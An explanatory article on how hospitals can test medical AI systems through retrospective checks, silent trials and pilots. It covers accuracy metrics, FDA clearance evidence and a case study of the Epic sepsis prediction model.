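# Testing medical AI in a hospital pilot: what the results can and cannot show about safety

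## What a hospital pilot is and why clinicians ask for one

A hospital pilot is a small, time-limited use of a new product or procedure in real care, before the hospital decides whether to adopt it more widely. Hospitals now pilot artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs, such as predicting which inpatients will deteriorate, reading X-rays and scans, and drafting notes or suggesting diagnoses with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. A pilot puts an *AI system* on the ward, meaning the model together with the software, data feeds and screens through which clinicians or patients use it. Each system has an *intended use*, which is the condition, patients, users and setting its makers had in mind.

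Clinicians who first see a medical AI system in a vendor's presentation often ask whether any hospital has piloted it. This is a sensible question, but it combines four questions that need different evidence: whether the system is accurate on patients like theirs, whether it fits the way they work, whether anyone was harmed, and whether patients do better with it than they would without it.

A vendor can honestly say yes to the pilot question while having evidence on only one of the four subjects of fit, harm, accuracy and patient outcomes. For example, the vendor might reply that a hospital of similar size used the system for three months and the staff liked it. That is some evidence about fit but little about harm, because three months at one hospital is short and perhaps nobody was looking for harm. It is no evidence about accuracy unless someone compared the outputs with what the patients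 turned out to have. The staff's good opinion also cannot establish that patients did better, because there was no similar group treated without the system to compare them with.

### Five stages of testing

Medical AI is usually tested in five stages. These closely follow the pathway in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DECIDE-AI, a checklist for reporting early live studies.

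1. Retrospective check: the hospital runs the system on the records of past patients whose outcomes it already knows, and learns how accurate the system would have been on them.
2. Silent trial, or shadow mode: the system runs on current patients while its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care, and the hospital learns whether the accuracy survives contact with live data.
3. Live pilot: a few clinicians or wards see the outputs and may act on them, and the hospital learns whether the system fits the work and whether any frequent or obvious harm appears.
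4. Comparative trial: researchers compare care with the system and care without it, and estimate what difference it makes to patients.
5. Monitoring: after adoption, staff keep measuring accuracy, use and harm, and learn whether the earlier results still hold.

The first two stages make up most of what people mean by *local validation*, which is measuring a system's accuracy on the patients and data of the hospital that plans to use it. They come first mainly because neither exposes patients to the system's mistakes. Strictly, only the third stage is a pilot. In conversation, people also use the word for a silent trial, a free three-month licence or a full study with a control group, so it is worth asking a vendor which of these took place.

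Not every system needs all five. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) recommends evaluating systems before, during and after deployment, in proportion to their risk. A randomised trial may well be needed for software that recommends a treatment, but hardly for software that fills gaps in a clinic's appointment book.

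### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Vasey and colleagues compare the stages of testing medical AI with those of drug testing, which clinicians already know. Retrospective checks correspond to preclinical work. A live pilot resembles phases 1 and 2, the small early trials in which researchers look for safety problems and first signs of effect. The comparative trial corresponds to phase 3, and monitoring corresponds to phase 4, the surveillance of a drug after it reaches the market. The silent trial, in which a hospital computes predictions without showing them to anyone, has no true counterpart because nobody can give a patient a drug and withhold its effects.

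Comparing a short live pilot to a phase 1 drug trial is useful mostly as a warning. No doctor would prescribe a drug widely because thirty people took it in phase 1 without obvious harm, and a pilot deserves the same caution. But the two differ in two ways, and both make AI results harder than drug results to apply at another hospital.

With medical AI, the user is part of the intervention. A pill acts in much the same way whoever prescribed it, but an alert does nothing until a nurse or doctor reads it, believes it and acts, so two wards with identical software can get different results. Vasey and colleagues therefore want early studies to examine how users vary and how the system fits into existing work, as well as its accuracy. When a pilot is staffed by the enthusiasts who brought the system in, its results partly reflect how those particular people use it.

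An AI system also changes, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same through all its trials. Developers revise the system while it is a prototype and update it after release, and some systems keep learning from new data. Even an unrevised system can behave differently, because it works only from the patient's record. If a laboratory changes how it codes a blood test, the system receives different input even though the patients are the same. *Dataset shift* is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it now receives. Vasey and colleagues warn that even small shifts can alter clinical performance considerably and expose patients to unexpected harm.

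Surgery is arguably the closer comparison, because surgeons modify a new operation as they go and get better at it with practice. Vasey and colleagues point to IDEAL, a framework for testing surgical innovations, in which researchers refine the technique and study the operators' learning curves before anyone starts a large trial. A live pilot can let researchers do the same with an AI system and the clinicians who use it.

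### What the accuracy figures mean

Most of the numbers in a vendor's presentation come from comparing the system's outputs with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, a later diagnosis or the verdict of an expert panel. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 inpatients have the condition the system is meant to detect. The system gives each patient a score and raises an alert when the score passes a set level, the *threshold*.

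| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. A nurse who answers these alerts will find that about seven in ten flagged patients don't have the condition, even though the sensitivity and specificity seem high.

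A claim of "90% accurate" is less useful than any of these. The system above makes the right call for 895 of the 1,000 patients, while software that never raised an alert would be right for 950.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is moved to a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition, it flags 8 of them along with 99 patients who don't have it. The positive predictive value drops from 30% to about 7%, and the system becomes much worse to use. This is one reason an accuracy result from a specialist centre may mislead a general hospital.

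Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the first hospital lowers it, the system might catch 45 of the 50 patients but produce 190 false alerts. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, specificity would fall to 80%, and fewer than one in five alerts would be correct. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many false alerts the staff can work through.

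Two further measures concern the scores themselves. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the system scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. With 50 patients who have the condition and 950 who don't, there are 47,500 pairs to compare. An AUROC of 1 means that the system orders every pair correctly, and 0.5 is what chance would produce. AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so it is useful for comparing models but less relevant on the ward, where everyone works at one threshold.

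*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. Among patients given a 20% risk by a well-calibrated system, about 20% have the event. A system can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If a software fault halved every score, the order of the patients and the AUROC would not change, but a doctor would see 10% for a patient whose true risk was 20%, and might send the patient home.

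### Why clearance does not settle the matter

When asked about a pilot, a vendor may point out that the system has regulatory clearance. In the United States, clearance usually provides less assurance than the word suggests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts much clinical software as a medical device, and it has three routes to market for devices. Premarket Approval, the strictest, is for devices that could cause serious injury or illness, and it requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The 510(k) route is for a device whose maker can show "substantial equivalence" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate.

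Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2023. Of these, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through Premarket Approval. A 510(k) applicant does some testing but need not produce independent clinical evidence. The predicate may itself have been cleared because it resembled an older device, so a gap in the evidence can pass down a chain of devices. Lin and colleagues note that about a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI.

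The fullest survey of the evidence behind these decisions is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues took every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, collected the trial registrations cited in the agency's 510(k) summaries, and searched for related publications. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. They describe these trials as prospective, though their own breakdown classes four as retrospective. Twelve of the 34 had posted results. Three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

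Of the other 31 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another *surrogate outcome*, a measure that stands in for what happens to patients, and three measured aspects of workflow. Twenty-five of the 34 trials enrolled 500 people or fewer, and industry sponsored 32. Only nine reported results for any subgroup of patients. Trials often excluded groups such as pregnant women, people who did not speak English and people with mental impairment, though a hospital that buys the device will treat all of them.

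The true number is probably higher than three. Some summaries were not accessible in full, and Abulibdeh and colleagues did not search systematically for unregistered studies. A search based largely on clearance documents might well miss a trial that a university hospital began after clearance. But the conclusion would hold even if the count were far too low. If the search missed nine outcome trials for every one it found, the true number would be 30, about 2% of the devices. The count cannot support the claim that AI is worse than other medical devices in this respect, because the analysis included only AI devices.

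Lin and colleagues instead read the FDA's decision summaries and found similarly little evidence. Six of the 691 summaries reported data from a randomised trial and three reported patient outcomes. The two counts of three do not independently confirm each other, since the lists of devices overlap and the methods differ. More surprisingly, few summaries gave even basic accuracy figures. Sensitivity appeared in 24% and positive predictive value in 6%, so a clinician who wanted to work out how many false alerts to expect usually wouldn't find the necessary figures there.

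The existing evidence tends to come from the first of the five stages. Lin and colleagues found that 83% of the summaries that gave the timing of data collection relied on retrospective data alone. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 69% of devices were tested by retrospective analysis and 9% in formal clinical trials, while the remaining 23% reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to a predicate device.

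Reports of trouble after clearance are harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports for 36 of the devices they studied, including 30 injuries and one death, and manufacturers had recalled 40 devices, mostly for software faults. But many of these products are scanners or other machines with some AI inside, and the reasons for recall included low battery life and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. A lack of reports doesn't show that a device is safe either, because someone has to notice the problem, connect it with the device and file a report.

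This doesn't mean the FDA is failing at its own task. Clearance by equivalence was never a finding that patients do better, and it is a mistake to read it as one. Companies have little reason to test for that benefit unless someone asks them to. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward clearance, that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit, and that a slow trial may end after the version it tested is obsolete. They propose three stages, much like the drug phases: retrospective validation on diverse data before clearance, then a prospective study of at least 500 people in working clinics, then a trial across several centres with at least 2,000 people and outcomes that matter to patients. The order is sensible. The figure of 500 is less well supported, since they defend it mainly by observing that most current trials are smaller, which doesn't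 explain why 500 would be enough.

### What clinicians want to know, and what hospitals check

Clinicians say they want outside proof. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 1,692 US physicians, 88% called it important that a trusted body validate a system's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. Under half called it important that other physicians they know use it. A smaller group of 422 picked the two kinds of evidence they look for when deciding whether to use a system, and half chose peer-reviewed literature while 40% chose US clinical trials. So a nearby hospital's use of the system should, by itself, carry limited weight with them. The reported choices did not include a local pilot, so the survey does not show how physicians would rank one against a published trial from elsewhere.

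In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance metrics, while the clinicians were more concerned with how to use an output and what to do about it within their existing work. Some clinicians formed their own understanding of a system by experimenting with it. The sample is small and from one country, but this mismatch would explain why doctors can still ask about pilots after a presentation full of AUROC figures.

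Clinicians do care about metrics. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program*, one doctor wanted to hold the system to the standard of any other investigation: "what's the sensitivity, what's the specificity, what's the gold standard". Another had heard at a briefing that the sensitivity was high, and was reassured that an X-ray the system reported as normal most likely was normal. This is weaker reassurance than it seems. In the table above, 99% of the unflagged patients are free of the condition, but so were 95% of all the patients before anyone switched the software on. If the sensitivity fell from 80% to 20%, the figure for unflagged patients would still be above 95%. Nearly all patients are free of a rare condition, so the cases that matter are the ones the system missed.

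Other clinicians ask for evidence from their own setting. The physicians in *A qualitative study to inform the design and implementation of AI-driven diagnosis* wanted validation in real practice because diseases vary by region, patients differ and histories are often incomplete. The most concrete safety requests are in *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, a study about machine translation for families. One clinician asked for spot checks and a fallback plan in case the service did not seem to be working, and another wanted something like a randomised trial before relying on it.

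Besides clinicians' preferences, the record of one sepsis model supports checking locally. Epic, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, supplied hospitals with a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that when outside researchers tested the model, its AUROC was 0.63, far below the advertised performance. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all inpatients. If the condition in the table were sepsis, those rates would mean alerts for 180 of the 1,000 inpatients. Of those 180, 16 or 17 would have sepsis, and another 33 or 34 patients with sepsis would get no alert. A hospital could have discovered this by testing the model on its own past records, before any nurse had to respond to an alert.

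Many US hospitals say they now check their predictive AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated most or all of them, up from 63% a year earlier. 57% had checked most or all of their models for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients, and 58% had monitored most or all of them after adoption.

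*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but covered a somewhat wider group of hospitals, and its results are less reassuring. About 47% of hospitals carried out all three kinds of evaluation for most or all of their models, while 33% did not carry out even one of the three that consistently.

These figures probably overstate how much local testing hospitals do. Only about half of those invited replied, and the respondent was usually the head of information technology. The question also allowed data from the hospital "or health system", so a small hospital could count a test at a large sister hospital as local. And a yes may describe anything from an afternoon's test on last year's records to a long silent trial. Chang and colleagues found local evaluation more common at larger, urban and system-affiliated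 hospitals, which suggests that hospitals with the fewest specialists to catch a system's errors are also the least likely to have measured those errors.

All of these figures concern predictive models, but hospitals have since moved quickly into generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals were using it in the 2025 round of the survey, up from 32% the year before. The most common application was software that writes the clinical note from a recording of the visit, but 54% of hospitals also reported using some kind of AI for clinical decision support. Richwine and colleagues measured adoption and not testing, so there is no matching figure for how many hospitals had tried these systems on their own patients first. The 2024 data give some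 reason for concern, because Everson and colleagues found that 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three evaluations consistently for their predictive models were already using generative AI.

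## Checking the system on the hospital's own past records

A retrospective check needs only old records and some analysts' time, so it is a cheap way to find out that a system is unsuitable. If it is done carelessly, though, it can produce an excellent AUROC for a system that would be nearly useless on the ward.

### The procedure

The team first writes down the system's intended use in enough detail to settle later arguments. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) points out that a phrase like "predicts deterioration" is too vague, because nobody can tell from it what staff should do differently when an alert appears. A better statement might be that the system scores adults on the medical wards every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis in the next 12 hours, and that a nurse visits anyone who scores above 30. The team then knows which patients to include,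 which threshold to test and how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct.

Next, the team takes every eligible patient from a set period. This includes the ambiguous cases and keeps the condition as common in the sample as it is in the hospital. If the team instead picks 100 textbook cases of sepsis and 100 healthy people, the system will separate them easily, and the positive predictive value will apply only to a ward where half the patients have sepsis.

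The patients in the test must also resemble those the hospital plans to use the system for. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for the second version of Epic's sepsis model, based on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. But 68% of those encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that wanted alerts for its inpatients would overestimate the model's performance if it relied on the higher figure.

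The team should define the true outcome before anyone looks at the scores. This is hard for sepsis because no single test settles the diagnosis. Dutta and colleagues tested one model against three standard definitions. In their data, 5,832 cases met Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, while 2,366 met a definition based on Medicare's quality measure. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 with a public health surveillance definition to 0.94 with the Medicare one. Two vendors' figures are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same definition. Dutta and colleagues also read 35 randomly chosen records to confirm that their database queries worked, a check that takes little effort but is easy to skip.

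For a system that reads medical images, the correct answer might come from a biopsy or from radiologists who have not seen the system's output. For a language model that suggests diagnoses, clinicians often have to grade the answers against criteria they wrote beforehand, which limits how many cases a hospital can test.

Then the analysts rebuild the inputs as they stood at the moment of prediction. A record opened today contains results, corrections and diagnosis codes that nobody had at the time. If a nurse draws blood at 1 pm and the laboratory reports the result at 3 pm, the database may still file it under 1 pm. A careless reconstruction will then give the result to the system two hours early. The analysts therefore need to know when each item became available. If they cannot recover those times, they can avoid the problem by running a silent trial, which uses live data.

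The team scores the patients with the exact version and settings that the hospital plans to use. If the vendor has trained the system on the hospital's own records, the test patients must come from a different period. Dutta and colleagues trained a model on encounters from early 2023 and tested it on those from March to August 2024.

When a system produces a new score every 15 minutes, evaluators must also decide what to count as one prediction. Many studies keep only the highest score from each hospital stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did this for 31,951 stays and found an AUROC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they instead tested hour by hour whether the scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every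 true one.

Length of stay explains part of the gap. Half the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so the system had little time to raise a false alert about them. The count by stay is useful for estimating how many patients the system will ever flag, but the hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences. The drop was less steep in other evaluations of the same model, which used versions tuned to local data and found AUROCs of 0.75 or more for single predictions.

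Once the scores are in, the team examines four things:

- AUROC, to see whether the system ranks patients well.
- Calibration, by grouping patients with similar predicted risks and counting how many had the event. Some scores are not probabilities at all. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from the model they tested did not mean a 60% risk.
- Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value at the threshold the hospital will use, along with the number of alerts per day.
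- The same results in subgroups, such as age, sex, ethnicity and type of ward.

A hospital that relies on a published checklist may stop after the first of these. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, 2026) reviewed 46 frameworks and found that only about 16% covered clinical indicators such as predictive values or calibration.

Overall figures can hide poor performance in some groups of patients. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the model had a specificity of 88% overall but 68% among patients over 69, so nearly a third of those older patients without sepsis would have set off an alert. Among patients under 34, its sensitivity was only 35%. Results were similar for men and women and across racial groups, so a team that checked only sex and race would have missed the differences by age.

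### How common the condition is

Because positive predictive value (PPV) depends so heavily on prevalence, every hospital should calculate it for its own wards. The formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a system has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. On a ward where 10% of patients have the condition, among 1,000 patients it correctly flags 80 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who don't. The positive predictive value is 80 out of 170, or 47%. On a ward where only 2% have the condition, it correctly flags 16 patients in 1,000 and wrongly flags 98, so the positive predictive value is 14%. Staff who would answer every alert on the first ward might well start to ignore alerts on the second.

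A hospital cannot replace this check by putting its own prevalence and the vendor's sensitivity and specificity into the formula, because sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second Epic model at four US health systems, with the threshold set at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the encounters analysed involved sepsis and the positive predictive value was 20%. At the University of Michigan, sepsis was more than twice as common, yet the positive predictive value was 13%, because specificity was 83% there and 96% at MetroHealth.

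One hospital's threshold would not have worked at another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients.

### How many patients are enough

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on how many patients had the condition, and the total number of records matters only because it supplies them. The usual 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of cases]. For an observed sensitivity of 80%, this gives:

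| Patients with the condition | Margin of error | Records needed if 10% have it | Records needed if 2% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.5 points | 200 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 11 points | 500 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 8 points | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 250 | 5 points | 2,500 | 12,500 |

With 20 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from the low 60s to the high 90s, so the system might miss one patient in three or hardly any. Large databases can still have too few cases in a subgroup. Tuttle and colleagues had almost 32,000 hospital stays but only 54 cases of sepsis among patients under 34, so the sensitivity of 35% in that group has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

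In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) suggest aiming for a 95% confidence interval no more than 10 percentage points wide, though they admit that this target is subjective. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% that precisely takes about 250 patients with the condition, which is more than many hospitals see in a year if the condition is uncommon.

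Measuring calibration often takes even more patients. An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise against relying on this rule because the number needed also depends on the model and the patients. They simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients given a 90% risk, the estimated event rate ranged from about 60% to 100% by chance alone. For a real model that predicts deterioration in patients with COVID-19, they calculated that a validation study would need 949 patients, 408 of them with the event, mainly to measure calibration well.

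Free software called pmvalsampsize does these calculations. Riley and colleagues point out that a team with a fixed set of old records can also start from the number of records and calculate how precise the answer will be before working on the data. *powerROC* (2025) notes that the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI now requires researchers to justify their sample size when they publish.

A hospital that will use the model only to send alerts might manage with a smaller study than one that will show doctors a percentage risk. Riley (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, returns to the COVID-19 example and examines how much the decision to use the model would improve with more data, judged by the model's net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones. Assessing this took considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration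 precisely. The smaller study would still need enough cases to detect a dangerously low sensitivity.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published what they described as the model's first independent validation. They examined about 38,500 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552, or 7%, involved sepsis. They defined sepsis using criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, rather than billing codes, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

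The hospital's threshold was a score of 6. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the positive predictive value at that threshold was 12%. The model flagged about 6,900 hospitalisations, of which roughly 840 involved sepsis, and missed about 1,700 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company called the set-up hypothetical and objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. It said the threshold was low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. It also calculated that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

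The objection about the threshold is weak. A score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Singh says in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the hospital actually used it and that many others used 5 or 6. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts but missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC, which does not depend on one.

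Epic's figure of 183 patients is 7% of the 2,552 cases, which matches the researchers' own figure for cases that the model caught and clinicians had missed. Finding 183 overlooked patients has some value, but the model flagged about 38 hospitalisations for each of them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the nurses would have been doing.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes and its onset by when a clinician intervened. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study elsewhere that supports this explanation. It used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the same version. The hospitals also differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

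Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own data. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at their four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the independent results were close to Epic's own (0.83 to 0.86). But the alerts remained a burden, because staff would have had to assess or silence 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

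All four health systems trained the new model locally before using it, so these results apply only to the locally trained model. They also don't show that patients did better. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, so a hospital that hears good reports about "the Epic model" should ask which version they refer to.

### How a check on past records can mislead

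The error that most inflates a system's results is giving it information that staff entered after the event, or after a clinician had begun to suspect it. Researchers call this *data leakage*. For example, the first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics for suspected sepsis does not need a sepsis alert.

A second Michigan study, of 77,000 adults, measured how much difference the timing made. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, hardly better than chance, when they used only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. Repeating the analysis with earlier and earlier cut-offs is also the best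 way to detect leakage, because a steep fall suggests that the system has been responding to clinicians' actions.

Short warning times are another sign. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the first version of the model in two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

The second version does better on this test, though some doubt remains. At the four systems Wong and colleagues studied, the AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when they counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no fall under the Sepsis-3 definition when they used blood cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff. When they used the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75.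 That drop is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis.

Leakage takes other forms in other kinds of system. A chest X-ray taken after treatment for a collapsed lung may show the drain, and an image reader can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. A language model that reads the whole chart may find the diagnosis in a discharge summary. Sometimes the same measurement is both an input and the outcome. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, looked for this in 26 studies, because a model that receives a patient's blood glucose can easily "predict" a condition that doctors define by blood glucose. If accuracy falls sharply when analysts remove one input, they should check whether that input revealed the outcome.

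Faulty outcome labels are harder to notice, because the system and the label may share the same error. Automated versions of Sepsis-3 count a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. Suppose a hospital treated 50 patients for sepsis and the system flagged 40 of them, a measured sensitivity of 80%. If the staff overlooked another ten patients with sepsis and the system flagged four of those, the analysis will count the four as false alerts, even though the system was meant to find such patients. It will count the other six as true negatives. The true sensitivity is 44 out of 60, or 73%.

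The remedy is for clinicians to read charts, especially those of patients who died or went to intensive care without the label, and a sample of those behind the supposed false alerts. Using records from before the hospital switched on any similar system also helps. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that their definition of sepsis required, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

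Sometimes the label measures the wrong thing. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. It could have looked accurate when checked against costs. The fault appears only when someone compares the scores with a direct measure of illness for each group.

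Excluding records can also hide failures. The second Epic model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues, following the developer's advice, left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was highest, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases but only about 42% of all cases, counting the excluded patients as missed. A change in how common the condition is can signal this problem. At Michigan, sepsis fell from 5.9% of encounters to 4.1% after the exclusions. A report should state how many patients with the condition the team left out and why.

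With language models, there is a further risk that the training data included the test cases. That data can include published case reports, exam questions and public collections of anonymised records, often with the answers. A model may then reproduce a diagnosis that it could not have worked out from the facts of the case. Outsiders can rarely rule out such overlap because few developers disclose all their training data.

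Some signs suggest that a model saw the test cases during training, though none is conclusive. The model may do clearly better on cases published before its training data ended than on newer cases of similar difficulty. It may complete a case word for word from the opening lines, or keep giving the published diagnosis after someone has changed the finding it depended on. A hospital's private records are more reliable test material than published cases, provided that the vendor has not trained on them. The most reliable are the records of patients who arrived after the developer finished training the model.

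## Running the system silently on current patients

Running the system on current patients, with its outputs hidden from the people treating them, avoids two of the problems with old records. Nobody has to reconstruct past charts, and the new cases cannot be in the model's training data if training has already finished.

### How to run one

The team fixes the model version, the settings and the threshold, then connects the system to live data. The team can test the connection by replaying old data through it. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, planned this check for a model that estimates the risk of deterioration in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit. They would send recorded patient signals through the live software and compare the results with those of an existing program. Any difference would come from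 the software, since the patients are the same.

The system's outputs go into a store outside the medical record. Hiding them from clinicians protects patients from untested advice and keeps the predictions from influencing the outcomes used to check them. A surgeon who sees that the system predicts surgery may be more inclined to operate, and the prediction will then look correct.

A hospital that wants clinicians' opinions of the outputs can ask people who are not treating the patients. The intensive care protocol uses trainees who have no responsibility for the patients' care during the study. They scan a code at the bedside and record their own estimate of the risk before seeing the model's, so the team gets a human judgement that the model has not influenced.

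The team logs every input with its arrival time, every output, and every failure with its cause, if known. The log should include patients who never received a score. If such a patient turns out to have the condition, the analysts count the case as missed, because in live use no nurse would have received an alert.

Someone who has not seen the outputs then establishes what happened to each patient, using the same definition as in the retrospective check. This can take months if the outcome is an operation or a late diagnosis. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that an apparent false alarm may concern a patient whose deterioration the clinicians noticed and prevented. Reading the charts behind a sample of false alarms gives some idea of how often that happens.

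Finally, the team compares the results with requirements that it wrote down before the trial. In an invented example, a hospital runs a system for 90 days on 3,000 patients, of whom 150 have the condition:

| Measure | Required for live use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 70% | 120 of 150, or 80% (lower end 74%) |
| Positive predictive value | At least 20% | 120 of 500 flagged patients, or 24% |
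| Alerts | No more than 8 a day | 1,000 in total, or 11 a day |
| Scores delivered on time | At least 99% | 96% |

This system is accurate enough, but it fails because it sends too many alerts and some of its scores are late or missing. Each flagged patient set off two alerts on average, which a retrospective check that counted patients would not have shown. Allowing only one alert per patient would reduce the number to between five and six a day. The late and missing scores may be harder to fix. If they all came from one outage, the ward was without the system for more than three days, and in live use the staff would have needed a fallback.

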